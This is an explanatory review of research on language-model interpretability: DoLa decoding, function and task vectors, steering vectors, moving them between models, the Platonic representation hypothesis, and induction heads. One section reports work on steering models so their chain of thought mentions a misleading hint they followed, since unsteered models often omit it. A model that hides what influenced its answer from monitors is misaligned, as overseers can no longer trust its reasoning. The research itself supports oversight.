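Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State. The last layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.5 and "Olympia" 0.4, while the earlier layer $M$ gave them 0.5 and 0.05. The ratios of the last layer's probabilities to layer $M$'s are 1 and 8, so DoLa favors "Olympia", with a normalized probability of 0.89. DoLa assumes that a plausible answer is available early and that the true one gains on it in later layers. Chuang and colleagues saw signs of this in Llama 1 7B. When it named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last layers, but those for words such as "was" had settled by the middle. They tested DoLa mainly on four sizes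 of Llama 1. It also helped MPT-7B, a model from another developer, but not a small GPT-2.

### Function and task vectors on 36 models

Da Silva and colleagues tested models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks: giving antonyms, past tenses and capital cities, and translating single words between English and four other languages in both directions. For each model and task, they measured accuracy with five examples in the prompt, then how much of that accuracy a vector could recover with no examples. The table shows the percentage of model–task pairs that reached each level of recovery.

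| | At least 50% of five-example accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The default settings use roughly as many heads as Todd and colleagues did and add the vector at its natural size. The search tried eight head counts, from 2 to 1,024, and eight strengths, from 0.5 to 64. Each figure uses the best layer for its combination of head count and strength. In a 32-layer model, the search therefore compares about 2,000 settings on a test of 50 word pairs, so some of the 52% is probably luck.

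The 90% level is demanding. Todd and colleagues' own vectors recovered an average of 57.5% of GPT-J's performance, so most of their original successes would have missed it too. The 20% figure therefore reflects both failure to transfer and a limit the method had from the start. The 50% column is a fairer test of transfer, and the default settings still fail it in more than half of the pairs. The decline is clearer for task vectors, because the original study reported 80 to 90% in every model, while nearly a third of the new pairs fell below 50%.

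The failures don't follow a simple pattern. Da Silva and colleagues tested task vectors on seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, and all seven did reasonably well. With function vectors, many models failed to translate from English into another language. Further training to follow instructions tended to improve results with function vectors but worsen them with task vectors.

Function vectors worked about as well on OLMo 2 as on its predecessor, but gave uneven results on Gemma 2 and especially poor ones on its 27-billion-parameter version. AlphaEdit had also failed on a Gemma 2 model, while MEMIT succeeded on OLMo 2. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) similarly reports that function vectors rebuilt for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, using 16 to 80 heads chosen separately for each task, could not get any Gemma 3 model to perform a task from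 the vector alone. Da Silva and colleagues did not run task vectors on Gemma 2 or OLMo 2 because changes in a software library had broken the task-vector code.

### A few heads and one layer

Function vectors rely on a small set of attention heads carrying the task. This seems to hold in GPT-J, where a vector built from two heads did almost as well at naming capital cities as any larger one. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector had no effect on the same task until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and accuracy kept rising until the vector included 512. The method did little to localise the task in Mistral, since it needed half of the model's heads.

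The best number of heads also depends on the task. Translating from English worked best with 64 or 128 heads, and the other tasks generally worked best with fewer. In GPT-J a few heads mattered for every task, but in Llama 3.1 8B the important heads differed from task to task. Todd and colleagues choose one set of heads by averaging over all tasks, which suits GPT-J much better than Llama 3.1 8B.

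Both kinds of vector also need at least one layer where adding them works. In some models, Da Silva and colleagues found no such layer. In the others, the best layer varied widely between models and between tasks in the same model. Task vectors often scored well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, so a user who copied the layer number from a paper would often see no effect. Function vectors also needed different strengths in different models, and some that failed at the default strength of 1 recovered much of their accuracy at a different strength.

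*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests why the layer is hard to predict. In models trained on synthetic tasks for the study, task vectors formed naturally, but they were often weak and mixed with information about the particular query, and the layer where they would appear was uncertain. Adding a term to the training objective made a strong vector form at a chosen layer. Ordinary training has no such term, so there is little reason to expect task vectors to form at the same layer in two models, or to be strong and separate from query information in either.

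### DoLa's scoring error

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. The multiple-choice version usually scores an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, which are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total. They instead added up the values of $F$ without applying the softmax. Da Silva and colleagues found that these values were positive, so every extra token raised the total, which favored longer answers.

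Adding up token scores favors longer answers when the scores are positive and shorter answers when they are negative. For a four-token answer and an eight-token answer, a score of 0.5 per token gives totals of 2 and 4, while −0.5 per token gives −2 and −4. For several TruthfulQA questions the longest answer is the true one, so the mistake made DoLa look more truthful.

To check this, Da Silva and colleagues left out DoLa and took the ordinary model's raw output scores, shifted them to make them all positive, added 20 to each, and skipped the softmax. The table shows the results for Llama 1 7B in percent. MC1 is how often the top-scoring answer is the true one, and MC2 is the share of probability given to true answers.

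| Llama 1 7B on TruthfulQA | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 25.7 | 40.6 |
| DoLa, without the softmax | 31.6 | 61.8 |
| Ordinary model plus 20, without the softmax | 31.8 | 61.5 |
| DoLa, scored correctly | 31.8 | 52.0 |

Adding a constant, which carries no information about truth, reproduced the published improvement almost exactly. On MC1, the constant scored higher than the incorrectly scored DoLa in all ten models. With correct scoring, DoLa still helped Llama 1, but its gain on MC2 fell from 21 points to 11.

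### DoLa on ten models

The next table gives correctly scored results, in percent, for all ten models with and without DoLa. FACTOR is a second benchmark that tests whether a model prefers a factual continuation of a news passage over false ones.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
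| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Llama 1 is the only model that improved on all three measures by more than a point. Pythia gained on TruthfulQA but lost on FACTOR, and Qwen 2 72B lost 17 points on MC2. Da Silva and colleagues chose each model's settings by the MC1 or FACTOR score they then reported, which should favour DoLa. Small differences in the table mean little, because their appendix gives different baselines for Qwen 2 7B and the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. For Qwen 2 7B, the appendix baseline would turn a small loss into a small gain, but it is identical to a DoLa score elsewhere in the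 appendix, so it is probably a copying error.

The logit lens shows that in most of these models, the true and false answers both have very low probabilities through most of the layers, then both rise sharply at the same layer. The early layers therefore don't favour the plausible wrong answer, although DoLa assumes they do. If layer $M$ gives "Seattle" and "Olympia" about the same tiny probability, dividing by that probability leaves the two answers in the same order. That would explain why several models have the same score with and without DoLa.

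### Causes that the tests did not confirm

Da Silva and colleagues looked for a property that separates the models where the methods work from those where they don't. They considered whether a second training stage, which many developers now run on higher-quality text at a lower learning rate, might produce the jump in probabilities in the late layers that makes DoLa fail. They tested this on OLMo, which went through both stages and has public checkpoints from throughout training. The checkpoints from the end of each stage behaved alike, and the jump had already appeared after 100 billion of about 2.75 trillion tokens. So the second stage did not cause the jump in OLMo, though it might in other models.

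They also compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vector lengths, vocabulary sizes, activation functions, attention types and context lengths, and found no pattern. The one exception was Gemma 2 9B, which Google trained partly to imitate a larger model's outputs (distillation). Under the logit lens, its early layers already give one token a probability of nearly 1. The comparison can't show that distillation is the cause, because Gemma 2 differs from the other models in many other ways.

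Training data remains a possible explanation, but Da Silva and colleagues could only speculate about it. GPT-J, on which function and task vectors both worked in the original studies, was trained on about 400 billion tokens, while Llama 3 was trained on over 15 trillion and Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion. Models trained on more text are also newer, use different designs and usually come from different companies, so a survey of finished models can't separate these causes. Separating them would require training models that differ in only one factor.

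### Behaviours that are hard to steer

*Steering off Course* doesn't cover the mean-difference recipe. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, had already tested it on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, with 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and personas. They measured how far the model leaned towards the matching answer by

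$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

where a logit is the raw score the model gives a token before the softmax. They steered at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line to $m$. The slope of this line is the steerability. If $m$ is −1, 0 and 1 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model the wrong way.

The averages that Panickssery and colleagues reported hid a lot of variation. For several behaviours, the vector pushed almost half of the inputs in the wrong direction, partly because of the answer format. Some behaviours were easier to steer when the matching answer was labelled A, others when it was labelled B, and there was a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". These biases remained even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the data they used to build the vectors.

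Mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer in Llama and Qwen. The rank correlation between the two models' steerability scores was 0.77, and 0.59 when the researchers added instructions to the prompt that the vectors had not been built with. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not the model, which is a little strong for a study of two models. A rank correlation of 0.77 means that the two rankings share roughly 60% of their variation. It doesn't show whether one model is harder to steer overall, because halving every Qwen score would leave it unchanged. Both models also answered the same questions, so the effect of the dataset includes quirks of those questions as well as the behaviour they were meant to measure.

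Later work supports the weaker claim that some behaviours are much easier to steer than others. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) covers 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of public figures, and found that success depended heavily on the type of behaviour. Studies disagree on whether the geometry of the activations can identify the steerable behaviours in advance. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that it can, but the 50-behaviour study found that how well the examples separate did not predict success.

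Vectors also carried over better to a new prompt when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, although this correlation was weak. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do. Prompting may be the better choice anyway. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares 23 methods on models of two sizes. None of the activation-steering methods had a stronger effect than prompting without causing more side effects.

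### Steering a model to mention its hints

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested the mean-difference recipe on newer models and a harder target. Many models now write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people who monitor them want it to mention whatever influenced the answer. Nguyen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. They used another model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and built the steering vector from responses that did and responses that did not.

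The method worked reliably in only one of three models, Gemma 3 12B. On questions from the exam MMLU, the share of its responses that mentioned the professor rose from 62% to 89%. Among its answers that followed the hint, the share that never mentioned the hint fell from 31% to 5%. Mentions of the professor also rose by 10 points on a set of reasoning puzzles and by 6 on graduate-level science questions. Gemma 3 4B showed almost no change on any of the three question sets. Qwen 3.5 9B showed almost no change on MMLU or the puzzles and a gain of 5 points on the science questions, or about seven responses out of 136. Across all four kinds of hint on the science questions, its rate of mentioning the hint rose only from 47% to 48%.

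In Gemma 3 12B, the construction method and source dataset made little difference to how well the vector worked. Four ways of constructing it gave gains of between 24 and 28 points on MMLU, including one with a target text that mentioned no particular hint. A vector built from one dataset worked about as well on another as that dataset's own vector. The size of the effect depended on the questions the vector was applied to, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding. The gap between the two Gemma models shows that it also depends on the model, even within one family.

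The near-zero results are weaker evidence than the positive ones because Nguyen and colleagues may not have steered at the best layer. They trained a probe at each layer to predict whether a response would mention the hint, then steered at the layer with the best probe. The probes fitted their training data perfectly but often did little better than chance on new science questions, and a probe's accuracy did not predict how well steering worked. For Qwen, the chosen layer ranged from 4 to 25 depending on the hint. Tan and colleagues instead tried steering at every layer and found one layer in each model that suited most behaviours.

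The effective steering strength may also have differed between models. Nguyen and colleagues scaled every vector to the same few lengths in all three models, but a vector of length 5 has a larger relative effect on a model whose activation vectors are shorter. Qwen did show a marginal gain of 4 points at the greatest strength they tried. Showing that Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 4B can't be steered this way would require testing every layer, with strengths set relative to the size of each model's activations.

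## Can a steering vector be moved from one model to another?

A steering vector can usually be moved to another model through a linear map, and it still steers there, though often less strongly than a vector computed in the new model. The results so far came from computing a separate vector in each model. Moving a vector instead saves little work, because a mean-difference vector needs only a few hundred examples, while a map between two models needs thousands of sentences. Moving vectors is mainly interesting as a way to compare how models represent concepts. If a direction found in Llama also works in Gemma, the two models must represent the concept in corresponding ways, at least roughly.

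### Fitting a map between two models

Two models' residual streams differ in length (2,304 numbers in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, 3,584 in the 9-billion one) and in what each coordinate means, so a vector has to pass through a map fitted on text that both models read. Sadeghi and Becker ran models $A$ and $B$ on thousands of Wikipedia sentences and recorded the residual stream of each at the last token, at a fixed layer. They then looked for the matrix $M$ and offset $b$ that best predict $B$'s vector from $A$'s, by minimising

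$$\sum_x \|h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - b\|^2 + \alpha \|M\|^2$$

The second term penalises large entries in $M$ to reduce overfitting. The sentences are unlabelled and have no special connection to the concept. If a truthfulness vector still works after the move, both models must encode truthfulness along directions that the map learned to match from ordinary text.

### Steering vectors and probes need different rules

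A steering vector is a displacement. Suppose steering moves $A$'s state from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$. The matching state in $B$ moves by

$$\big[M(h_A+\delta) + b\big] - \big[M h_A + b\big] = M\delta$$

so the steering vector for $B$ is $M\delta$, and the offset drops out.

A probe $w$ turns a state into a score, $w^{\top}h_A$. To use it in $B$, we have to get from $B$'s state back to $A$'s, which takes a second map fitted in the other direction, $h_A \approx M' h_B + b'$. Substituting gives

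$$w^{\top}h_A \approx w^{\top}(M'h_B + b') = (M'^{\top}w)^{\top}h_B + \text{constant}$$

The constant shifts every score equally, so the probe for $B$ is $M'^{\top}w$.

The two rules can give different answers for the same vector. Take two models with two-dimensional states and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M' = M^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A state $(x, y)$ in $A$ becomes $(x+y,\, y)$ in $B$. Let the concept be the second coordinate, so that $(0,1)$ is both the probe and the steering vector in $A$. Raising $y$ by 1 raises both coordinates by 1 in $B$, so the steering vector becomes $M(0,1) = (1,1)$. The second coordinate in $B$ is still $y$, so the probe stays $(0,1)$. Swapping these two vectors in $B$ causes errors. Steering with $(0,1)$ raises $y$ but also lowers $x$ by 1, and probing with $(1,1)$ gives $x + 2y$ instead of $y$.

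If $M$ is a rotation, its inverse equals its transpose, so the two rules agree. A larger disagreement between them in practice therefore suggests that $M$ is further from a rotation.

### Moving vectors within a model family

The simplest map between two models can be fitted without any text. Every language model has an unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per token and turns the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token. Models in one family usually share a tokenizer, so their unembedding vectors are already paired by token. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) fitted a least-squares map on 100,000 of these pairs and used it to transfer steering vectors.

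Researchers tested moved steering vectors in Llama 3 for behaviours such as corrigibility, sycophancy and preferring immediate rewards. In GPT-2, they subtracted a moved toxicity vector on 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. In most cases the moved vector had an effect similar to that of the target model's own vector, although for Llama 3 they reported only curves with similar trends and no summary number.

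Their explanation starts from the model's last step, where a token's score is the dot product of the final residual stream and that token's unembedding vector. Adding the unembedding vector for "wait" to the stream therefore makes "wait" more likely. Because each layer adds to the stream, a vector added in an early layer can still be present at the end. Steering vectors often lie close to the unembedding vectors of related words. For example, after the steering vector for immediate rewards was moved from Llama 3 8B to the 3B model, it was near the vectors for "simpler" and "immediate". A map that matches the two models' vectors for the same words would move such a steering vector correctly.

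This account suggests that matching unembeddings are important, but Gemma 2 is a problem for it. Lee and colleagues compared the angles between the unembeddings of 20,000 tokens across models and found high agreement within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but low agreement within Gemma 2. They did not report moving vectors between Gemma 2 models, but two other groups did, with at least partial success, using maps fitted on activations. Similar angles between unembeddings therefore can't be required for every kind of map.

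Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, mapped the internal states of Gemma 2 2B to those of Gemma 2 9B using ten million tokens of text. They propose that models trained on similar data learn the same large set of features, and that each model compresses those features into its own smaller space. If two models also activate the same features equally strongly, a linear map between their states must exist. For most tasks in the multiple-choice behaviour questions that Tan and colleagues had used, the 9B model's preferences when steered with the moved vector correlated highly with its preferences when steered with its own vector.

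That test is weaker than it looks because the same 9B model answers the same questions in both conditions. At a steering strength of zero, the correlation would be perfect for any vector, and at a small strength it would still be high. Bello and colleagues also add the map's offset to the steering vector, although the derivation above shows that the offset should cancel.

Their evidence for shared features has a more serious problem. They took 16,384 feature directions from each model, found by others with sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into many separate directions), and fitted a linear map from one set to the other. The error was about 114, far less than for random matrices. But if each direction has length 1, as is usual for these autoencoders, the whole target matrix has size $\sqrt{16384} = 128$, and even 3,584 unrelated columns would fit it with an error of about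 $128\sqrt{1 - 3584/16384} \approx 113$. The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger. The fit is therefore no evidence for shared features, though the steering results may still be evidence for them.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested their maps by running one model's early layers, mapping the output into the other model, and running that model's later layers. With GPT-2 small feeding GPT-2 medium, the prediction loss was 3.08, close to the small model's own 3.07 and worse than the medium model's 2.77. With Gemma 2 2B feeding the 9B model, it was 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36), so the Gemma map loses information that the larger model uses.

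They steered the Gemma models to answer English prompts in 20 other European languages, using a mean-difference vector for each language. The table gives the percentage of responses in the target language for some of these languages.

| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
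| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Hungarian | 2 | 1 | 72 | 6 |

Chen and colleagues score each language by dividing the moved vector's performance by that of the target model's own vector, capping the ratio at 1. French gets a perfect score in the 9B model, but mostly because the model's own French vector barely worked. Lithuanian and Latvian count as complete failures in the 9B model, where their own vectors did nothing either. Greek and Czech are the clear failures. Vectors for languages that are common in web text moved better, and since they fitted the maps on web text, that text may have contained too little Greek to fit the maps well. If so, the maps caused the failure, and the two models could still represent Greek in matching ways.

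Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred even less well. In the instruction-tuned Gemma models, a moved vector never beat the target model's own, and moving vectors from the small model to the large one generally gave weak results. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed these vectors at the last token of a chat prompt, close to the special markers that separate turns. The map was trained on web text, which doesn't contain those markers, so it never learned to handle them. Some instructions also had only about ten example pairs.

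### Moving vectors between families

*Atlas-Alignment* (2025), a first test across developers, reports moving concept directions from Gemma to an instruction-tuned Llama with several kinds of map. An orthogonal Procrustes map, which is the closest-fitting rotation or reflection, worked best at every layer. It kept much of the effect of Llama's own vectors. A linear regression did worse and beat random steering less consistently.

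Sadeghi and Becker's November 2026 study is the most careful comparison, because it moves both probes and steering vectors between the same models and evaluates each against the target model's own probe or vector. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer about 44% of the way through each model. The two main concepts were truthfulness, from TruthfulQA, and sentiment, from Yelp reviews.

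**Within one model, the best detector is not the best steering direction.** The mean difference $\Delta\mu$ ignores how much examples vary within each class. Suppose true and false answers differ on average by $(1,1)$, but the variance within each class is 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. A good probe mostly ignores the noisy first coordinate and points along $(1/9, 1)$, whereas moving a typical false answer to a typical true one still takes $(1,1)$. Sadeghi and Becker built a range of directions between these two extremes:

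$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction suited to probing, and a very large one gives the mean difference. They compared steering effects at an equal side effect, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on 200 unrelated sentences, so that no direction could win just by pushing harder.

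For both concepts in all three models, probing worked best near the small-$\lambda$ end and steering worked best closer to the mean difference. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time (chance is 50%), compared with 60 to 89% for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, a direction at about the best probing setting had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. In Gemma, the mean difference barely detects truthfulness (60%) but still steers the model. The best settings for probing and steering were separated in this way in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

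The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better. Part of this gain came from computing the directions on longer texts than the ones being steered. With matched texts, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, but the best steering directions still lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did.

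**Probes kept more of their performance than steering vectors did when moved between models.** The next table shows each moved direction's performance as a percentage of what the target model's own direction achieves. For probes, this is performance above chance.

| From → to | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
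| Llama → Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Probes kept 81 to 91% and steering vectors 44 to 93%, with steering vectors keeping less than probes in 11 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count 80% or more as strong sharing and under 50% as weak. By those criteria, only the probe was shared in one case, both were shared in two, and the other nine were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the thresholds. They describe the result as a consistent tendency, which seems right. The 12 cases involve only three models, and each model appears in eight of them.

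Part of the gap also comes from how detection is measured. The detection score has a ceiling, so a probe near the top can lose a third of its separation between the classes and still keep about 85% of its score above chance. When Sadeghi and Becker recomputed the results on a scale without this ceiling, probes kept 65 to 79% and beat steering in 9 of the 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness. The maps also explained less of the variance for texts about truthfulness and sentiment (13 to 47%) than for neutral text (48 to 70%), so some of the lost steering effect may come from the maps.

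The controls support using separate rules for steering vectors and probes. Steering vectors worked better under the steering rule than under the probe rule in all 12 cases. Probes moved into Gemma with the steering rule kept between −10% and 17% of their above-chance performance, compared with 86% to 91% with the probe rule. A Procrustes map moved probes about as well as the fitted maps in 10 cases, but did worse when moving sentiment probes into Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test the Procrustes map on steering vectors.

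The third concept was "unknown", meaning that the model has no correct answer to a question. The test used 4,000 factual questions from PopQA, with several answers sampled for each. Steering towards "unknown" raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that varied between samples, but by only 2 to 5 points on wrong answers that the model kept repeating. It rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a random direction did so about as often. When moved to another model, the steering vector kept 30 to 79% of its effect on the wrong answers that varied, while the probe kept 89 to 96% of its performance. This is the strongest evidence that steering vectors transfer less well than probes, because these probes are further from perfect performance and all six model pairs show the gap on either scale.

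### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which is one proposed reason why steering vectors can be moved between models. Their main new evidence was that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly agree on which pairs of items are similar, although one kind learns from images and the other from text. If every good model learns the same relations among things, a simple map should exist between any two models.

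Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether internal directions also affect the output in similar ways across models. In 23 language models from five families, they computed for each word the direction at a given layer that, averaged over many contexts, most raises the model's tendency to produce that word then or later. They compared the angles between these directions across models, scoring similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical up to scale). Late layers of models from different families scored 0.78 on average, the unembeddings alone 0.64, and a version with shuffled words 0.002.

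They then fitted a single rotation on 6,000 words and used it to move the vectors of 300 other words between models. Steering towards "dog" should also make "puppy" likelier, so they checked whether each moved vector changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words in the same pattern as the target model's own vector. In late layers, the rank correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.78 for the best unrestricted linear map and about zero for a shuffled rotation. The rotation's correlation was therefore 92% of the best linear map's, which does not mean that the moved vector had 92% of the effect of the target model's own vector.

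Murphy and Brostow used a rotation to move word vectors from language models into image classifiers trained without text. The rotation achieved 84% of the effect of the best linear map, but only 23% of the classifier's own steering effect, and 20% in the opposite direction. Two-thirds of the rise in the target's score was shared with related classes, such as other kinds of dog. Shuffled rotations did almost nothing, so the transfer is real, but it falls far short of a common representation.

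A rotation does so well partly because transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it. Otherwise, one could stretch or skew the stream, adjust the neighbouring matrices, and leave the model's outputs unchanged, so the angles between its vectors would be arbitrary. Normalisation rules out all such changes except rotation and uniform scaling, which fixes the angles within each model but doesn't explain why two models should have the same angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the Platonic hypothesis explains this, and they leave the test to future work.

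Their results also suggest more modest explanations. The language models all learned to predict the same vocabulary from overlapping web text. Agreement rose with size only up to about a billion parameters, then levelled off. Vision models trained without labels or text did not align on this measure at all, which suggests that the agreement depends on training with words or named classes.

### Objections to the hypothesis

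Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the usual similarity scores rise with a model's width and depth even when nothing is shared. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence on overall structure disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions against reading this as a contrast between local and global structure, because the measures that still show convergence after the correction also differ from the others in what they compare.

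This objection applies less to the steering experiments, because a shuffled map fails to steer however large the models are. But a vector can steer even if distances don't match between the models, so these experiments don't support the stronger hypothesis either.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that, among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, randomly initialised models were more similar to one another than trained ones were, so much of the measured similarity must come from the shared transformer design. Among trained models, the agreement was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and it was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even if models do converge on a shared statistical model, this doesn't establish that they all represent a single underlying reality,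 and some of the agreement may be spurious correlation.

None of these critics denies that maps between models can be useful. Chen and colleagues used theirs to initialize a sparse autoencoder for a larger model from one trained on a smaller model, and reached the same quality with 30 to 50% less computation.

### Shared representation and shared mechanism

When a map fitted on neutral text successfully transfers a truthfulness probe from Llama to Qwen, the two models must encode information about truthfulness in directions that correspond linearly. This is good evidence that they share a representation of truthfulness at the mapped layers. When the transferred steering vector also works, Qwen's later layers evidently respond to that direction in a broadly similar way to Llama's.

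Neither result shows that the models do the same computation. Sadeghi and Becker found that sentiment vectors moved into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had little alignment with Gemma's own mean-difference vector (cosines of −0.17 and −0.02) but still had about 70% of its steering effect. Different interventions can produce the same behaviour, as Wang and Veitch also found when trained edits to randomly chosen heads matched edits to the heads that seemed to encode truthfulness.

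The way the map is trained can also make two models look more or less alike than they are. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that a map trained to make the combined model produce the right outputs can be too forgiving, because it can exploit quirks in how the receiving model makes decisions. A map trained only to match activations can be too strict, because it counts differences that the later layers ignore. The steering studies here fit their maps on activations or unembeddings, which avoids the first problem, but weak transfer may then result from the second.

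A map fitted at one layer also contains no information about how each model computes the activations at that layer. Llama and Qwen could compute matching directions for "true" with quite different attention heads and MLPs, so even if a steering vector transfers well between them, a weight edit to the corresponding MLP may not work.

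## When do two models share a mechanism?

An edit designed around one model's mechanism should carry over to a second model that has the same mechanism. Trott argues that researchers can't say which models share a mechanism until they define "the same mechanism." A list of components isn't enough, because an attention head's number has no meaning outside its own model. Swapping all the weights of head 1 in layer 3 with those of head 6 in the same layer leaves the model's outputs unchanged, and a second training run could give head 1's job to any head in the layer.

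Many interpretability researchers hope for universality, which *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) defines as different models learning similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. Trott borrows from neuroscience to make universality testable. No two brains match cell for cell, but researchers still recognise types of cell by what they do, when they are active and what they connect to. Similarly, Trott proposes that circuits in two models can correspond in function, in position, in when they emerge during training, in how they relate to other components, and in where they sit in the space of possible weights. His main example is the induction head.

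### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" occurs early in a story and the model has just read "Mrs" again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely (treating each word as one token). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two heads in different layers do this together.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the next. The vector at "Dursley" now records that "Mrs" came before it.
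2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" searches for a token that "Mrs" preceded. It finds "Dursley" and raises that token's probability.

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by feeding the model a random sequence of tokens twice. To qualify, a head must attend to the token that followed the current one in the first copy, and its output must make that token more likely. Because the sequence is random, the model can't have memorised it. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, models that had just formed these heads got better at completing later mentions of "Dursleys". They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

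### Five kinds of correspondence

Two models correspond in function if each has components that do the same job, wherever those components are. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in transformers of many sizes, but not in ordinary one-layer models, which have no earlier layer for the previous-token head that induction heads rely on. But a head can show the induction attention pattern without the model depending on it. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) tests for this dependence by removing the heads and measuring how much worse the model performs.

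Matching positions in two models can mean the same layer number or the same relative depth. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that induction heads were mostly in the early-to-middle layers and that the heads carrying function vectors tended to be slightly deeper.

Induction heads also emerge at similar times. In Olsson and colleagues' models, they formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, though this range is not universal. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits a formula in which the timing depends on how many texts the model sees per update and how long each one is. Its predictions held up across three random seeds, which set a model's starting weights. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) found that three smaller circuits have to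 come together first, and that the timing depends on the training data.

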